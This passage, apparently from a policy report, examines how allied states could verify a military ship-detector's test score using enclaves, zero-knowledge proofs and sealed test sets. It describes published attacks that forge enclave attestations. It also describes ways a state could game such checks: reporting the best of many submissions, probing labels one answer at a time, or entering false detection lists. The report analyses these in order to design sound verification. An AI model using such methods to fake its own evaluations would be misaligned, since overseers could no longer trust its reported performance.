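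#### What it costs

Schnabl and colleagues tested a language model with 8 billion parameters in an Amazon enclave that could not use a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that normally runs AI models. Processing 100,000 tokens, or word fragments, cost $5.80 in the enclave, compared with $2.61 on a similar processor without an enclave and $0.12 on an ordinary GPU. They also had to compress the model to fit it in the enclave. The compressed model scored 51.4% on a general knowledge test, while the uncompressed version scored 58.9% on the GPU. If A had to compress its detector in this way, B would get a trustworthy score for the compressed version, not for the original.

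Newer GPUs have their own enclaves, and the performance loss from using them has fallen a great deal. In *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) ran models with 7 and 30 billion parameters and found that the same GPU handled roughly 11 to 21% more work with the protection off. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) tested the more recent B200. They measured a loss of only 1 to 3% when they configured the software well, including for a model with 229 billion parameters, and 30 to 40% when they did not. They work for a confidential computing company, and they measured speed but did not test whether the protection holds.

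The enclave's slowdown hardly matters for a test of 1,000 images, which would finish in under three hours even if A's detector ran a hundred times slower.

#### How researchers have broken enclaves

Security is a much bigger problem. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built a device that sits between a server's processor and its memory and records the traffic. They used it to extract an Intel chip's attestation key from a fully updated machine. They could then sign false attestations, and run work outside the enclave while still passing NVIDIA's check. The equipment cost under $1,000, whereas earlier work had put the price at about $170,000. Intel and AMD regard physical attacks like this as outside what their chips are meant to resist.

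If the machine were in A's building, A could therefore invent a score of 99% and attach a valid signature to it, or read B's images. If it were in B's building, B could copy A's model.

Some attacks do not require physical access to the machine. The Tom's Hardware article *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* reports that a team at ETH Zurich used only software to read and alter the protected memory of AMD servers and to forge attestations. The attack worked every time, and AMD issued patches in April 2026. A month later, *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) described another software attack that extracts a root secret behind the attestation keys of an older generation of AMD chips.

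Companies that rent enclaves from a reputable cloud provider can reasonably accept these risks, but states face more capable opponents. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against a well-resourced government. The chip makers in these tests are also all American, which may concern a European navy if A is the United States.

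A and B could put the machine in a room that both of them guard, inspect it together, and destroy it afterwards. This would bring back much of the cost of the laboratory, although the guards would never hold the secrets. They could also run the test on enclaves from two different makers and compare the scores. Schnabl and colleagues point out that this makes a false score harder to produce but a leak more likely, because an attacker has to break only one enclave to get the data. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes hardware that would reveal only the result of a test, but A and B cannot buy it yet.

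### A zero-knowledge proof

Cryptography can remove the need to trust a chip maker. First, A publishes a commitment, a short value that reveals nothing about its model but that A cannot later match to a different model. A zero-knowledge proof then lets A prove to B that a calculation on the committed model gave a stated result, without revealing the model.

Luck and colleagues set out a safe order for the steps, in which B also commits to its images at the start so that a third ally could later check the proof without seeing the images.

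1. B commits to its test set.
2. A commits to its model.
3. B reveals the images and labels to A.
4. A runs the model and produces a proof that the committed model labelled 960 of the committed images correctly.
5. B checks the proof.

The third step is a serious drawback because A needs B's images to compute the proof. A's secret stays completely protected, but B has to reveal the images and can never use them to test A again. Secure multi-party computation, in which several parties calculate a result without pooling their data, could protect both secrets, but it usually requires even more computing resources.

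The order of steps 2 and 3 prevents the attack with rigged training data. Luck and colleagues examined nine published schemes for certifying models and found six at least partly vulnerable, often because a provider could see the test data before committing or because the scheme allowed public test data.

They also calculated how much a passed test proves. Let *t* be the error rate that A claims and *δ* a margin. B accepts the model if its error rate on *n* test images is at most *t* + *δ*, and can then be confident that the true rate is at most *t* + 2*δ*. The chance of failing a model that meets A's claim, or of passing one whose true rate is above *t* + 2*δ*, is at most 2e^(−2*n**δ*²). With 10,000 images and a margin of two percentage points, that is below 0.1%. For the same confidence with 1,000 images, B needs a margin of about six points, so if A claimed a 4% error rate, a passed test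 would establish only that the true rate is below about 16%. The formula is conservative because it holds for any error rate. A standard 95% confidence interval for 40 errors in 1,000 images is much narrower.

#### What it costs

Checking a proof takes seconds at most, but producing one is slow. *zkComposer* (Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues, 2026) reports the fastest figures for image models, achieved by splitting each proof into parts and working on them in parallel on a machine with 192 processor cores. Other measurements come from *Jolt Atlas* (2026) for a tiny language model on a laptop, *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) for a language model with 7 billion parameters, and *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) for one with 13 billion. The last column assumes that A makes 1,000 proofs one after another.

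| Model | Time for one proof | Time for 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, an older image classifier | 9.8 seconds | 2.7 hours |
| nanoGPT, 0.25 million parameters | 14 seconds | 3.9 hours |
| VGG16, an older image classifier | 20.6 seconds | 5.7 hours |
| GPT-2, on 64 tokens | 30.6 seconds | 8.5 hours |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 388 seconds | 4.5 days |
| A language model with 13 billion parameters | about 15 minutes | 10.4 days |

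An overnight run is acceptable for a test that an ally needs once a year. A ship detector would probably take longer than the two classifiers, because it works on large pictures and has to find the ships as well as name them. *ZKTorch* (2025) can produce proofs for RetinaNet, an object detector with 34 million parameters that takes images of 800 by 800 pixels, on a server with four terabytes of memory. Proving even 1,000 short answers from a large language model would take a machine days.

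Almost all of this effort goes into proving that the model produced the answers. Proving that they were marked correctly takes little time. *Hermes Seal* (2026) describes a proof of the marking for a vehicle's object detector on five images, which took about 0.14 seconds. The detector failed because it found only four of the five safety-critical objects. However, the system does not check that the detector produced the list of detections, so a dishonest state could enter a false list with better results.

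*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* also offers a much faster method, which takes milliseconds and checks a path through the network. Its proofs are larger, at 3.4 megabytes instead of 183 kilobytes. They also include the model's weights along that path, so A would reveal a little more of its model with every image.

### What armed forces have tried

| Option | What each state gives away | What B can verify | Whom they must trust | Main cost |
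|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared protocol | Its scores and test conditions | Very little, but the scores are comparable | Each other's testers | Staff time |
| Redacted assurance case | A shows B most of the file, and B's reviewers the rest | A's records support its claim | A's record-keepers and B's reviewers | Weeks of work by cleared experts |
| Sealed test set | Both secrets, to a laboratory | A's score on B's images | The laboratory | A secure site with cleared staff |
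| Secure enclave | Only the score and some hashes, if the chip is secure | A's score on B's images | The chip maker and the guards | A jointly guarded machine |
| Zero-knowledge proof | B gives A its images, and A reveals only the score | A's score on B's images | The cryptography and its software | Hours or days of computing |

The AUKUS partners avoid the problem by exchanging the models themselves, and they have worked on common standards that resemble a shared protocol. Britain's AI Model Arena is similar to a sealed test set, but the ministry tests its suppliers' models on its own benchmarks, without a third party or a second state. No two states appear to have announced that they reviewed a redacted assurance case for a military AI system, or that they used an enclave or a zero-knowledge proof to check each other's scores. The closest example for enclaves is the civilian trial with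 GPT-2, and zero-knowledge proofs of model scores are still at the research stage.

Armed forces have paid for related work. Bogdanov (2023), in *On Collaborative Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity Operations Between Allies*, lists several projects at Cybernetica, the Estonian secure-computing company that employs him. The US Air Force's research laboratory worked with the company on a standard way for allies to exchange warnings of cyberattacks, and the US Navy's research office funded cryptographic methods for building AI systems jointly with allies. These projects are meant to help allies share data or build a model together, and none checks a score that one ally has reported to another.

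### What a true score leaves open

#### Repeated tests

Scores on a test set become less reliable as it is reused, even if the test set stays secret. Suppose A submits forty versions of its detector, all with a true accuracy of 94%, and reports the best score. On 1,000 images, luck typically moves a score by about 0.75 percentage points either way. If the versions make their mistakes independently, the best of the forty will score about 95.6% on average. Real versions tend to make many of the same mistakes, so the effect would be smaller, but it would still favour A.

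A can do much better in the version where it has the images and B marks its answers. It changes one answer at a time and checks whether the score rises or falls. After about 1,000 submissions, it knows most or all of the labels.

B can also abuse repeated tests. If it submits separate sets of night images, foggy images and images of only wooden boats, the scores will reveal the detector's weaknesses, which A was trying to keep secret. The states should therefore agree on the number of runs in advance and write that limit into the enclave's program or the laboratory's instructions.

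But B has good reason to want a separate result for each condition. As a compromise, B could set a limit for each condition and learn only whether the detector met all of them. That pass or fail result carries one bit of information, compared with up to ten for a score out of 1,000. B would need more than 1,000 images, because dividing that number among twelve conditions leaves only about 83 for each.

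#### The model on the drone

An attestation or a proof applies to one exact file. If A compresses the model to fit the drone's processor, or retrains it the following week, the hash changes and the score no longer applies. A might simply forget to tell B.

Schnabl and colleagues deal with this by keeping the model in an enclave after the test as well. Each answer then comes with an attestation that the tested model produced it. That would suit a planning tool in a data centre. A patrol drone would need a suitable chip and enough radio capacity, and A would have physical possession of the drone, which makes attacks on attestation keys easiest. During a joint exercise, B's officers could instead pick a few drones at random and compare each installed model's hash with the tested model's hash. They would have to trust the equipment that reads the hash and would learn nothing about the drones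 they did not pick.

#### The mission

B has confirmed that the detector scored 96% and that the same model is on the drone. But the guarantee from Luck and colleagues covers only new images from the same source as the test images, and the other methods cover no more than that. If B took its 1,000 images on summer patrols and the frigate sails in January, the score is of little use for predicting how well the detector will work on that voyage, even though it is correct.

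Cryptography cannot fix this, because the fault is in B's choice of images. B has to compare its images with the waters, seasons and opponents it expects, and collect more of any that are poorly covered. B may learn more about conditions it has never photographed by sending reviewers to read A's assurance case than from another run in the enclave.
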